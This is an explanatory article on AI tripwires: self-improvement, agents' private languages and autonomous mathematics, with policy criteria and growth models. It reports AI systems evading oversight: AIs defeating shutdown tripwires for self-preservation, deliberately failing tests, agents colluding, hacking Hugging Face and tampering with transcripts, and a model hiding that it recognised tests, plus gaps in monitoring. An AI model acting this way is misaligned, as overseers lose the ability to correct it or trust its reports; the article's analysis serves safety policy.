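# Tripwires for advanced AI: recursive self-improvement, agents' own languages and autonomous mathematics

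## The proposal and where it came from

In AI policy, a tripwire is a development, named in advance, that triggers a response people have already agreed on, such as closer scrutiny, a pause or a shutdown. Agreeing early matters because by the time the development arrives, the company that has it will have spent a great deal of money to reach it, its rivals will be close behind, and arguments for carrying on will be easy to find.

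The possible tripwires examined here are AI that improves AI without people, agents that communicate in ways people cannot read, and AI that does original mathematics on its own. Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 until 2011 and later chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, described all three in talks and interviews over about three years, but he did not develop them into a complete policy.

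### What each development would look like

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well or scores well on tasks. An agent is an AI system, usually built around such a model, that pursues a task over many steps using tools like a web browser or a code editor.

AI agents can do research, including research into better ways to train models. Schmidt described where that might lead in a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in March. In his scenario, a technology company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an AI research agent and, because agents need only electricity, is soon running perhaps a million of them. They work on raising models' test scores, and progress accelerates. This becomes recursive self-improvement when each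 improved system is also better at making the next improvement.

Schmidt described agents with a private language in an interview at the TED conference on 11 April 2025, which TED released as *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025). He asked the audience to imagine that each of them was an agent that took in English, put out English and had a memory. Then one of them decides that human language is inefficient, and the group switches to a computer language of its own. Observers can no longer tell whether the group is doing something terrible or something wonderful. Agents' messages are one of the few ways people can directly see what agents are doing. Another is the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, which also helps only as long as a person can follow it.

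Autonomous mathematics has a real example. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) described an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, so the case falls short of the far end of autonomous mathematics, where AI works without human guidance and chooses its own questions.

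Developers and outside testers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to learn whether it has reached any of these points. A tripwire must be tied to an evaluation or an equally definite observation. Otherwise, when people are supposed to respond, they will still be arguing about whether anything has happened.

### Two senses of the word, and how a red line differs

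The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "tripwire" in a narrower sense in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a monitor that watches a powerful system while researchers test it in a closed environment, and shuts the system down if it seems to be behaving dangerously.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, warned that an advanced AI might try to get round its tripwires or remove them. According to one well-known theory, such an AI will develop subgoals such as self-preservation and gathering resources, whatever its main goal, with few exceptions. A shutdown would frustrate these subgoals, so the AI would have a motive to defeat the tripwires, and it could do so if it fully controlled its own hardware. They proposed putting the tripwires behind security boundaries inside the container, where the AI can neither reach them nor learn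 what they are. However, every major software isolation product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any of them would hold against an intelligence greater than ours.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later applied the word "tripwire" to capabilities that oblige a developer to have particular safeguards in place, which is much closer to how policy writers use it now. Bostrom's tripwire responds immediately and automatically to what a system does. A capability tripwire is triggered by what a model *could* do, even if it has never misbehaved, and people then respond over days or months. A model can't disable a policy the way it might disable a monitor, but it might deliberately do badly on the test (Babcock and colleagues already expected an unsafe system to falsify tests), and the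 people who must respond can hesitate.

Both senses differ from a red line, which marks something that nobody must ever do or build. Schmidt gave an example at TED when he called the US military's rule on human control of weapons a line "we can't cross". Crossing a red line means that something has already gone wrong. Crossing a tripwire calls for a response, but it may be expected and even welcome, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be to most mathematicians. Drafting a tripwire therefore means planning that response, rather than writing a prohibition and finding a way to enforce it, as a red line requires. Most loose talk about "lines" in AI doesn't specify which kind is meant.

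### Schmidt's statements, in order

Schmidt's "capability ladder" dates from December 2023, shortly after the boardroom crisis at OpenAI. In *When To Stop AI*, published in the magazine *Noema*, Gardels asked him to describe the ladder and say where AI development should stop. The low rungs were things companies had begun to build, such as a model that calls itself repeatedly in chain-of-thought reasoning. Next came a system that corrects its own errors and learns from them, for instance while writing software. Schmidt saw this as the beginning of real artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Then came full recursive learning, in which each thing the system learns lets it learn more. Eventually the ladder would include "new results in science discovered and proven by AI on its own". He then turned to a system that decides for itself which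 questions to work on.

Schmidt saw the "clear danger" in recursive self-improvement, autonomy and AI setting its own goals. Once a system picks its own questions, he wanted guaranteed red lines on its conduct, tests with governments as referees, and eventually a regulator strong enough to restrict training or release. He made no separate demand about the rung on scientific results, which concerns science in general. Mathematics fits the word "proven" better than any other field, but Schmidt did not single it out. The text supports at most the claim that AI proofs come shortly before the point where he wanted guarantees.

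In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a 2024 conversation with Gardels, Schmidt discussed AI agents working in groups. He predicted that different people's agents will combine to solve a new problem, and said "some believe" that they will develop their own language. At that point, he said, people will no longer understand what the models are doing. He asked whether we should then pull the plug, and seemed to say yes: "That's the limit, in my view."

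In the same interview, Schmidt said he expected capabilities to build up month by month, with the new world arriving within five years, rather than a single day on which everyone realises what has happened. If he was right about the gradual build-up, whoever sets a tripwire has to pick a point along it, and the choice will look somewhat arbitrary both before and after that point is reached.

In a talk at Harvard, which Nikola excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he combined self-improvement and private language in one prediction. He said that some years after AGI, computers will start talking to each other, "probably in a language that we can't understand", and their collective intelligence will climb very fast. His answer was to "unplug them all". He also told a deliberately simple story to explain why self-improvement worried him. Somebody tells a computer to learn everything. It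 learns French, science and politics, then learns about electricity, finds that it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply. The harm, which nobody in the story asked for, comes from an open-ended instruction and a system able to act on whatever it learns.

By the end of 2024 Schmidt's wording was softer. In an ABC News interview on 15 December, *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a 'remarkable' speed* (2024), he warned about systems that can improve themselves. "We need to seriously think about unplugging it," he said, as Confino reported the next day in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (2024). When the interviewer asked whether such a system might be able to resist, Schmidt said that somebody had better have a hand on the plug, metaphorically. Babcock and colleagues had raised the same difficulty about Bostrom's monitors,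 and Schmidt's reply doesn't resolve it.

Schmidt came closest to giving a formal list of tripwires in his April 2025 TED interview, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. He claimed that the industry has a set of criteria for when to unplug a system, but didn't name a company or document as the source. The criteria he listed were recursive self-improvement that people can't control, direct access to weapons, and systems deciding to copy themselves out without permission. Just before this, he said that unplugging was also the correct response to agents using a private language. He did not mention mathematics as a reason to unplug a system.

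The items on that list also differ in kind. People decide whether to connect an AI to weapons, so a red line suits that case better than a tripwire. Self-copying is an act that a monitor of the kind Bostrom describes could catch. Uncontrolled self-improvement is a process that may run for months inside a company, and it is by far the hardest of them to link to a specific moment.

Schmidt was no supporter of a general halt, either. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had argued at the same conference that laboratories should stop developing agents that act on their own. Schmidt replied that stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work, and that guardrails were the better course. There is a tension here. He wants to switch off particular systems at particular moments, which is a smaller thing than stopping a field. But a company that unplugs its best system because the system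 has begun to improve itself gives up its lead at the moment when the lead is worth most. The competitive pressure that Schmidt thinks would defeat Bengio's proposal bears on his own as well. (He has money in the field, including a data-centre company he started with friends, though it is hard to say which way that would bias him.)

On 1 December 2025, eight months after telling TED that the industry had its criteria, Schmidt told a forum at the Harvard Kennedy School that somebody would one day have to raise a hand and say things had gone too far. "It is not agreed to where that point is," he added, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. The two statements are just about compatible, since people can agree on what to worry about without agreeing how much of it is too much, but a tripwire requires agreement on both. He also mentioned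 that many people expected AI mathematicians within a year. He presented this as a forecast, alongside medical conjectures and newly discovered facts, and did not suggest it would be a reason to stop.

Schmidt's statements about whether AI has crossed the self-improvement tripwire have also changed. In 2025, City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* quoted him as saying that computers "are now doing self-improvement". That December he called recursive self-improvement "not true today", and in March 2026 he said it was "not happening yet". A post on X of 29 November 2026, reproduced in Mark (2026), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, attributes to him the statement that it is "occurring now, this month". AI changed a great deal over that period, which explains some of the shift, but his definition changed too. At different times he has described recursive self-improvement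 as a computer learning on its own, a computer learning things its owners can't see, and a million research agents raising test scores. A system could meet one of these descriptions years before another.

AI developers have since taken up the idea. In June 2026, Anthropic urged the whole industry, its own laboratory among them, to get ready to slow down together in case AI models start to develop the next generation of models (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The request includes both a trigger and a response, which Schmidt rarely linked firmly in his remarks.

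### Whether Schmidt named all three together

Eric Schmidt probably proposed these three tripwires once, in an episode of Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* recorded at the Abundance360 conference in 2024. Metacast's *How Governments Should Handle AI Policy & Deepfakes w/ Eric Schmidt* (2024) gives the release date as 2 May. According to a written summary, *Ex-Google CEO on Government AI Policy & Deepfakes* (2024), about seven minutes in he named recursive self-improvement, agents inventing their own languages and advanced autonomous mathematics as the points where danger begins. He added that a group of about twenty scientists he belonged to thought things were all right for now but worried about the future.

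This summary is a third party's paraphrase, and its phrase for the trio, "danger tripwires", may well be the summariser's own. It is decent evidence that the grouping goes back to Schmidt in the spring of 2024, but poor evidence of what he meant by it, because it gives no definitions and no reason for including mathematics. He has at least sketched arguments for the other two in his own words, saying that a self-improving system may take what it needs and that people can't supervise agents they can't understand. His remarks elsewhere on mathematics describe it as a step in a progression and make a forecast, so the case for treating it as a warning sign has to come from other people.

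## Deciding what deserves a tripwire

One way to choose tripwires is to describe a good one and then test candidates against that description, as Karnofsky did in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). His tripwires are part of if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, with a delay if they are not. He offered his list mainly to start a debate and expected further analysis to change it.

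### Karnofsky's five criteria

Karnofsky wanted a tripwire capability to meet these conditions:

- It connects to a plausible threat. A model with the capability, widely released without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already runs.
- Cutting that risk to a low level could take safeguards that are hard to put in place.
- Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
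- Its description is definite enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest practicable test of the capability.
- It might arrive fairly soon.

The condition about safeguards excludes dangers with a cheap, easy fix, because a developer can apply that fix today without waiting for a trigger. Tripwires are for protections that take a long time to prepare or a lot of money, such as guarding a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against state-backed thieves.

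The dollar figures are a proxy for a cost-benefit test. Safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. Karnofsky also considered how society would react. Safeguards against AI that is good at fraud might fail the test, because banks would respond to the early cases by spending more on detection.

The damage condition alone excludes few risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts. The paper itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming business as usual. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If three quarters of the areas meet the damage condition, most of the selection has to depend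 on the other conditions.

To judge what might arrive soon, Karnofsky mostly kept to things that some human experts can already do and that a person could do remotely by computer. Of his six candidates, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one is cheap mass persuasion, and the last is automating or greatly speeding up AI research. That last candidate is the only one of Schmidt's three developments on the list. Evading oversight, which is close to private language, appears only among further possibilities, and mathematics does not appear.

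Karnofsky set aside whether outsiders could check that a tripwire had been crossed. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that thresholds should be verifiable by people outside the company, enforceable by governments and likely to stay relevant as the technology changes. Verification will be hardest for AI research. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research skills increasingly to themselves.

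### Limit evaluations, and why an easy test only works one way

The most direct test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would be to have novices try it with the model. Nobody can run that test, so testers use increasingly indirect ones. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes three. Testers can replace the pathogen with a harmless substitute that is about as hard to produce. They can have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat service to find out where advice helps most. Or they can quiz the model on biology, which was the usual practice in 2024.

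Failing the quiz rules out the dangerous capability, because anyone who can guide a novice through the whole job can also answer the questions. Most biology students could pass and still be unable to make a weapon, so a pass doesn't show that a model has the capability. As models improve, they pass one easy test after another, and those tests can no longer rule the capability out.

This process ends with a limit evaluation. Karnofsky's version is the hardest test that someone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the capability, because laboratory conditions differ from those in the real world. But no practical test remains that could show this, so he argued that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability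 and act on that assumption.

When a model fails a test, the result is reassuring only if the testers got its best performance. The model might have passed with a different prompt, extra training or better tools, and if it failed deliberately, the result is not evidence that it lacks the capability. A model can also pass without having the capability if it memorised similar problems in training. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by introducing safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near.

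According to Anthropic's (2026) account of its revised safety policy, its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly. These results don't support a strong argument that the risk is either low or high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then and is married to its president, drew a lesson from this in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He now thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough to make a call for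 global action persuasive.

Whoever writes a tripwire therefore has to choose whether it triggers when a capability or behavior can no longer be ruled out, or when it has been shown to be present. The two triggers can sound alike in a policy document, but the first may come years earlier and will produce many more false alarms.

### Dangers, blind spots and proxies

Karnofsky's criteria suit capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. Other warning signs matter because people may be losing the ability to see what AI is doing, or because a harmless ability may suggest that a dangerous one is close. Of Schmidt's trio, recursive self-improvement roughly fits the first category, agents' own languages the second, and autonomous mathematics the third.

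Self-improvement is the dangerous capability. Schmidt imagined one company with a million AIs working as researchers. Karnofsky estimated hundreds of thousands or more, whereas each top team had at most a few hundred people in 2024. With that many AI researchers, progress might become too fast for any safeguard that depends on people to keep up.

If agents use a private language, the main loss is people's ability to monitor them, as in Schmidt's TED example. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Investigators would have much less evidence to work with if no one could read the messages on such a board.

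Mathematical ability matters here mainly as a proxy for the ability to do AI research. Code-breaking aside, a new proof seldom endangers anyone, but a system capable of long, original chains of reasoning in mathematics may soon manage them in AI research too. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected agents to improve at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development. However, one of them said that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research, which suggests that coding is the closer proxy. Chan and colleagues add that AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it is superhuman in general.

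These categories overlap. Chan and colleagues say that as people do less of the research themselves, they may lose the opportunities and expertise to catch problems, so self-improvement also weakens oversight. Karnofsky also valued AI research partly as a proxy, because he expected AI to learn it before most other kinds of research.

The three developments meet Karnofsky's five criteria to very different degrees. He assessed only AI research, and the rest of the assessment is a matter of judgement.

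| Criterion | Recursive self-improvement | Private language | Autonomous mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible threat | Strong: progress could outrun safeguards | Partial: the threat lies in what the messages conceal | Weak: proofs rarely do harm |
| Hard safeguards | Strong: needs security against states and a way to detect power-seeking models | Partial: insisting on readable messages is cheap unless unreadable ones work much better | Weak: no obvious safeguard to prepare |
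| Very high damage | Strong, though speculative | Partial: depends on what people fail to notice | Weak, except through what it predicts |
| Guides a limit evaluation | Partial: real research takes months to judge | Partial: testers can check whether readers recover the meaning, but need a pass mark | Strong for proofs, which software can check; weak for choosing good questions |
| Arrives fairly soon | Strong: AI already does much of the work | Partial: agents already coordinate in large groups | Strong: major proofs have arrived |

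On this scoring, only self-improvement deserves the kind of tripwire Karnofsky had in mind, one that can halt a company's work when crossed. The other two could still justify a smaller response, whose size depends on how much they reveal.

### How much a sign should change anyone's mind

Suppose that an AI system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that some warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous cases. All the numbers in this example are invented. The sign's value depends on how often it also appears when the system is safe.

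Take 2,000 such systems, of which 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are safe. The sign appears in 90 of the dangerous ones. If it also appears in 30% of the safe ones, that adds 570 cases, so the chance that a system showing the sign is dangerous is 90 out of 660, or about 14%. If it appears in only 5% of the safe ones, that adds 95 cases, and the chance is 90 out of 185, or about 49%. In symbols, with D for danger and S for the sign:

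P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

Choosing a sign that every dangerous system shows would help much less. With the 30% false-alarm rate, it would raise the 14% only to about 15%. Someone drafting a tripwire should therefore look mainly for a sign that few safe systems show. "An AI proves a new theorem" is a poor sign because plenty of harmless systems could do it. "An AI runs a research programme in a field it was never trained for" would probably be better.

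The calculation applies most naturally to proxies. With a dangerous capability, the sign and the danger are nearly the same, and most of the doubt is about whether the test measured the capability properly.

A loss of legibility differs from the other warning signs because it weakens all of them, making the absence of an alarm less reassuring. The better sign appears in 5% of safe cases. If monitors catch it in 90 of the 100 dangerous systems, not seeing it lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 0.6%. If agents switch to a language nobody can read and monitors catch only 40 of the 100, not seeing it lowers the chance only to about 3%.

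### The price of a false alarm

Whether a 14% chance of catastrophe justifies acting depends on what the action costs. Suppose that a pause costs $10 billion and prevents the catastrophe half the time, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the larger of Karnofsky's two figures. The pause then pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. After the weaker sign, the expected benefit of pausing is about $7 billion, which is less than the pause costs. After the stronger sign, it is about $24 billion, so pausing is worth the cost.

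A cheaper response can be justified even after the weaker sign. An outside audit that costs $100 million and prevents the catastrophe only one time in twenty would be worth nearly $700 million at that point. The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If it would cost $1 trillion, the expected benefit of the pause is several times its cost, even after the weaker sign. Much of the disagreement about tripwires comes from different estimates of that size. People who think the worst case is extinction will accept far more false alarms than people who expect something like a bad cyberattack.

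Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, thought it better to overspend slightly on monitoring signs that turn out to mean nothing than to miss a major change. Erring towards false alarms is sensible for monitoring, which takes few resources, but not necessarily for shutdowns. The weaker sign in the example gives more than six false alarms for every true one, and few people would still be listening after the third or fourth. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky feared that a company pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would mostly look as if it were crying wolf. He had also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because finding otherwise would have obliged the company to slow down. So a demanding response can also make misses more likely, because it gives the people interpreting the test a reason to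 conclude that a capability is absent.

### What people have proposed as warning signs

In *Agreement on AGI canary signals?* (June 2023), the futurist David Wood asked which signs people could agree in advance would show that an AI was about to move catastrophically beyond human control. He explained that naming a sign commits people to rethinking their view if it appears, and that optimists and pessimists can then try to settle which signs would count, not only how large the risk is.

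The answers on Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, the survey's own page, were selected for quality, so they can't show how common any view was. Several people named disobedience or attempts to gain power. One named AI systems communicating in language or code that people can't interpret, and another thought that advanced systems would probably do this anyway. One suggested watching the rate at which intelligence increases, which comes close to self-improvement. Nobody in the selection mentioned mathematics. Some doubted the whole exercise. One respondent had once considered the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation) a good warning sign but no longer did. A reader of Wood's blog remarked that almost everything on the list had already happened. The signs are worded so loosely that people could easily declare them crossed or dismiss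 them.

An earlier forum post, *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022), looked for measurable properties instead. Its list included a system's computing power, its opacity, its awareness of its own situation and whether it changes itself over time. The post set no thresholds and left open whether any exist.

Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method. Experts name the milestones on the way to some major change, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. The canaries are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that everything later must pass through. As a trial, the two drew a map themselves, using limitations of AI that 25 experts had named in interviews, and picked out three candidates:

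- representing the world in separate, reusable concepts
- flexible memory
- reasoning about things that can't be seen directly

On their map, the first of these would unlock mathematical reasoning. If they were right, a system that does original mathematics has already passed the point where the early warning should have come.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* tried to measure how informative such signs are. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three skilled general forecasters, and turned their suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how each answer would change their view on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The institute scored how informative each question was, with a maximum of 100%. The highest-scoring of the leading questions, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective.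 The most informative popular question from existing forecasting sites scored 0.3%. Eight forecasters is a small group, and a sign can score low because it is unlikely to appear, even if it would be very informative when it did. Still, the top-scoring sign would appear only after many people had died, which is far too late for a tripwire.

The experts in that study tended to care about advanced capabilities and whether researchers had made AI share human aims, whereas the forecasters put more weight on concrete harm. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split between people worried about AI and sceptics. Theoretical arguments did little to persuade the sceptics, but seeing AI demonstrate dangerous capabilities in the real world would change their minds. A tripwire on self-improvement could therefore go off and convince only people who were already worried,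 unless its test produces something a sceptic would accept as a demonstration. There is even less agreement on how to respond. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed mostly wanted companies to disclose a breach, but did not agree on what companies should do after that.

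## Recursive self-improvement: the argument and where to draw the line

The case for a tripwire on self-improvement goes back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his prediction that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

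Good's argument shows how each improvement could lead to another, but not that each round would come faster than the last, because better designers may also face harder problems. It also starts with a machine that beats people at everything, whereas AI companies are automating their research one task at a time. Forecasters have since built a simple model of the pace, and its outcome depends mostly on one number.

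### The feedback model

Let S be the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much useful research its AI can do on a given set of chips. If S doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or the same number doing work that is twice as useful. Let E be the total research effort put into the software so far. The crucial number, r, is how many times S doubles when E doubles. r falls as researchers use up the easy ideas.

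Now suppose that AI does all of the research and the company never buys another chip.

1. S doubles r times for every doubling of E, so S grows in proportion to E^r.
2. To double S once, E must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
3. That factor is the same every time, so each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
4. After each doubling, the AI does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, which is the same as 2^((1−r)/r).

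If r is 1.4, each doubling needs 1.64 times as much research as the last, and the AI does it at twice the speed, so it takes 0.82 times as long. If r is 1, the extra speed offsets the extra work, and each doubling takes as long as the last. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
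|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |

When r is above 1, the model eventually breaks down. With r at 1.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 33 months. Real software can't improve without limit, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how much better the software would get before then, which is what matters for safety.

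An r below 1 is only partly reassuring, because progress slows down but may start from a very high speed. With hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, as Karnofsky expected, the first doubling could take much less than six months. If it took one month, then even with r at 0.7 the software would become 32 times better in about ten months.

### Estimates of r, and the limits of computing power

The available estimates fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated r from the history of particular kinds of software and got about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, gave a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range allows both a quick fizzle, since at 0.4 each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last,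 and a rapid explosion, since at 3.6 each takes about 60% as long.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, uses a simpler model in which AI research ability grows at a rate proportional to its current level. This produces steady exponential growth, the same as setting r to 1. Lermen calls this assumption conservative, but it is closer to a middle case because estimates of r go as low as 0.4.

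This is uncertain partly because companies' research staff and stocks of chips have grown together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the past progress came from more thinking and how much from more experiments. This matters for the model because it assumes that the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers soars.

If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, extra AI researchers will soon run short of chips for experiments, and the intelligence explosion will stall. It will continue if thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which is true in 2025, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis, researchers and computing power substituted for each other easily. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models, they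 found instead that each was of little use without the other.

Those who expect an explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, learn more from small ones and reduce the compute that training needs, so that the same chips can do more. Sceptics answer that some methods work at small scale but fail at large scale, and that only large experiments will show which. Lermen's model also assumes that automated research can overcome slow experiments, limited data and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and Lermen acknowledges that others think these obstacles could prevent explosive growth.

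In practice the supply of chips is growing too. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, and that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Together these trends double "effective compute" (chips multiplied by software efficiency) roughly every 3.7 months. An AI company whose research is fully automated would also benefit from this growth in chips, for as long as factories and power stations could keep up.

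METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is evidence against a nearby limit, but only weak evidence about what happens after ten doublings. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

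### Research that people can't review

A second argument for a tripwire holds even if r is low. Lermen worries that automated researchers will produce far more than people can read.

Ten thousand AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would read roughly 100 million words a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity, that ratio would reach about a million within four years, before allowing for any improvement in software.

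These figures make the problem look slightly worse than it is. No research director reads everything that a large laboratory writes, and much of what agents produce is routine. Readers could also take random samples, which are good for finding habits but not rare events. If agents cut a particular corner in one transcript out of every thousand, people who read one in 10,000 transcripts from a huge output will soon come across it. But if a single transcript contains the one act of sabotage that matters, they have one chance in 10,000 of reading it.

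The obvious remedy is to have other AI systems read everything and summarize what matters, but people then depend on those summaries, which are useful only if the systems are reliable and honest. Lermen adds that people who supervise a competent automated process tend to stop checking after the first few rounds go well. False alarms make them even more likely to stop.

Building a trustworthy AI overseer is itself a problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Lermen expects automation to speed up this research less than it speeds up capabilities research. An automated researcher can work towards a higher score on a coding test, but no comparable score exists for honesty or for not seeking power. The tests that do exist can mislead, because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination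 of its Mythos Preview model, in which probes of the model's internal workings found signs that it had recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%.

The gap between the two kinds of research could narrow, because companies are automating alignment research too. Anthropic has run thousands of agents on it in parallel. Still, the argument implies that a tripwire should measure more than the pace of progress, because people could lose track of research even when it moves at an ordinary speed.

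### Would an AI improve itself, and does there have to be one AI?

The legal scholar Peter Salib accepts that an AI might be able to improve itself, but doubts that it would. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turns the usual argument for AI risk around. People have reason to fear a more capable system whose goals differ from theirs, and an AI has the same reason to fear an improved version of itself. (Salib uses "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

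Salib imagines an AI that runs a paper-clip factory and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the first one's hardware. Giving the new system the same goal may not help. If each system's goal counts only the paper clips it makes itself, the first AI has built a superior competitor. Salib thinks most of these problems also arise when an AI rewrites its own code.

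The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and giving an improved system the right goals. Salib expects AI to recognise the danger early and solve the problem of goals late, so a system of roughly human ability would prefer to delay improving itself. Competition among AIs might still push them all to go ahead, as it does with people, but Salib answers that AI systems may find it easier than people do to agree on restraint. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a while around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

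That condition is the weak point. AI companies now decide whether to build a better model, and they assign the research to AI agents. An OpenAI employee told Axios that AI systems there run experiments "as directed by humans", Scribner reports. The feedback model doesn't require any of those agents to want to improve itself, or to want anything at all. Salib also grants that people might build dangerous superintelligent systems without help from AI.

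An AI that did object would have to refuse the work, which would be easy to see, or do it badly on purpose, as it might on a test. So Salib's argument is somewhat reassuring about an AI that has escaped human control and could choose whether to upgrade itself, but much less so about a company automating its own laboratory.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler raised a different objection, to the idea that one AI does the improving. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of specialised AI services could automate the many tasks that make up research. One service might design a model, another might test it, and others might prepare data or write software. The technology would improve recursively without any single agent rewriting itself. Drexler thought that by the time self-rewriting agents were easy to build, there would be little reason to want them. People could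 guide and monitor the services' work without taking part in every step.

If Drexler is right, one classic danger shrinks, because there is no self-improving agent with plans of its own to protect. But Drexler still expected automated research to speed up AI progress, and the feedback model applies equally well whether S describes one machine or a thousand services. Lermen's problem remains too, since people still have to understand what all those services are doing. Drexler also acknowledged that the services could help bad actors, or help someone build a dangerous agent.

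A tripwire based on whether a particular model can improve itself could therefore miss a laboratory that is improving itself as a whole. It is safer to check which parts of the research process people still do.

### The ladder of automation

The work of building an AI model can pass from people to machines in roughly this order:

1. AI writes most of the code. People decide what to build, and check that it works.
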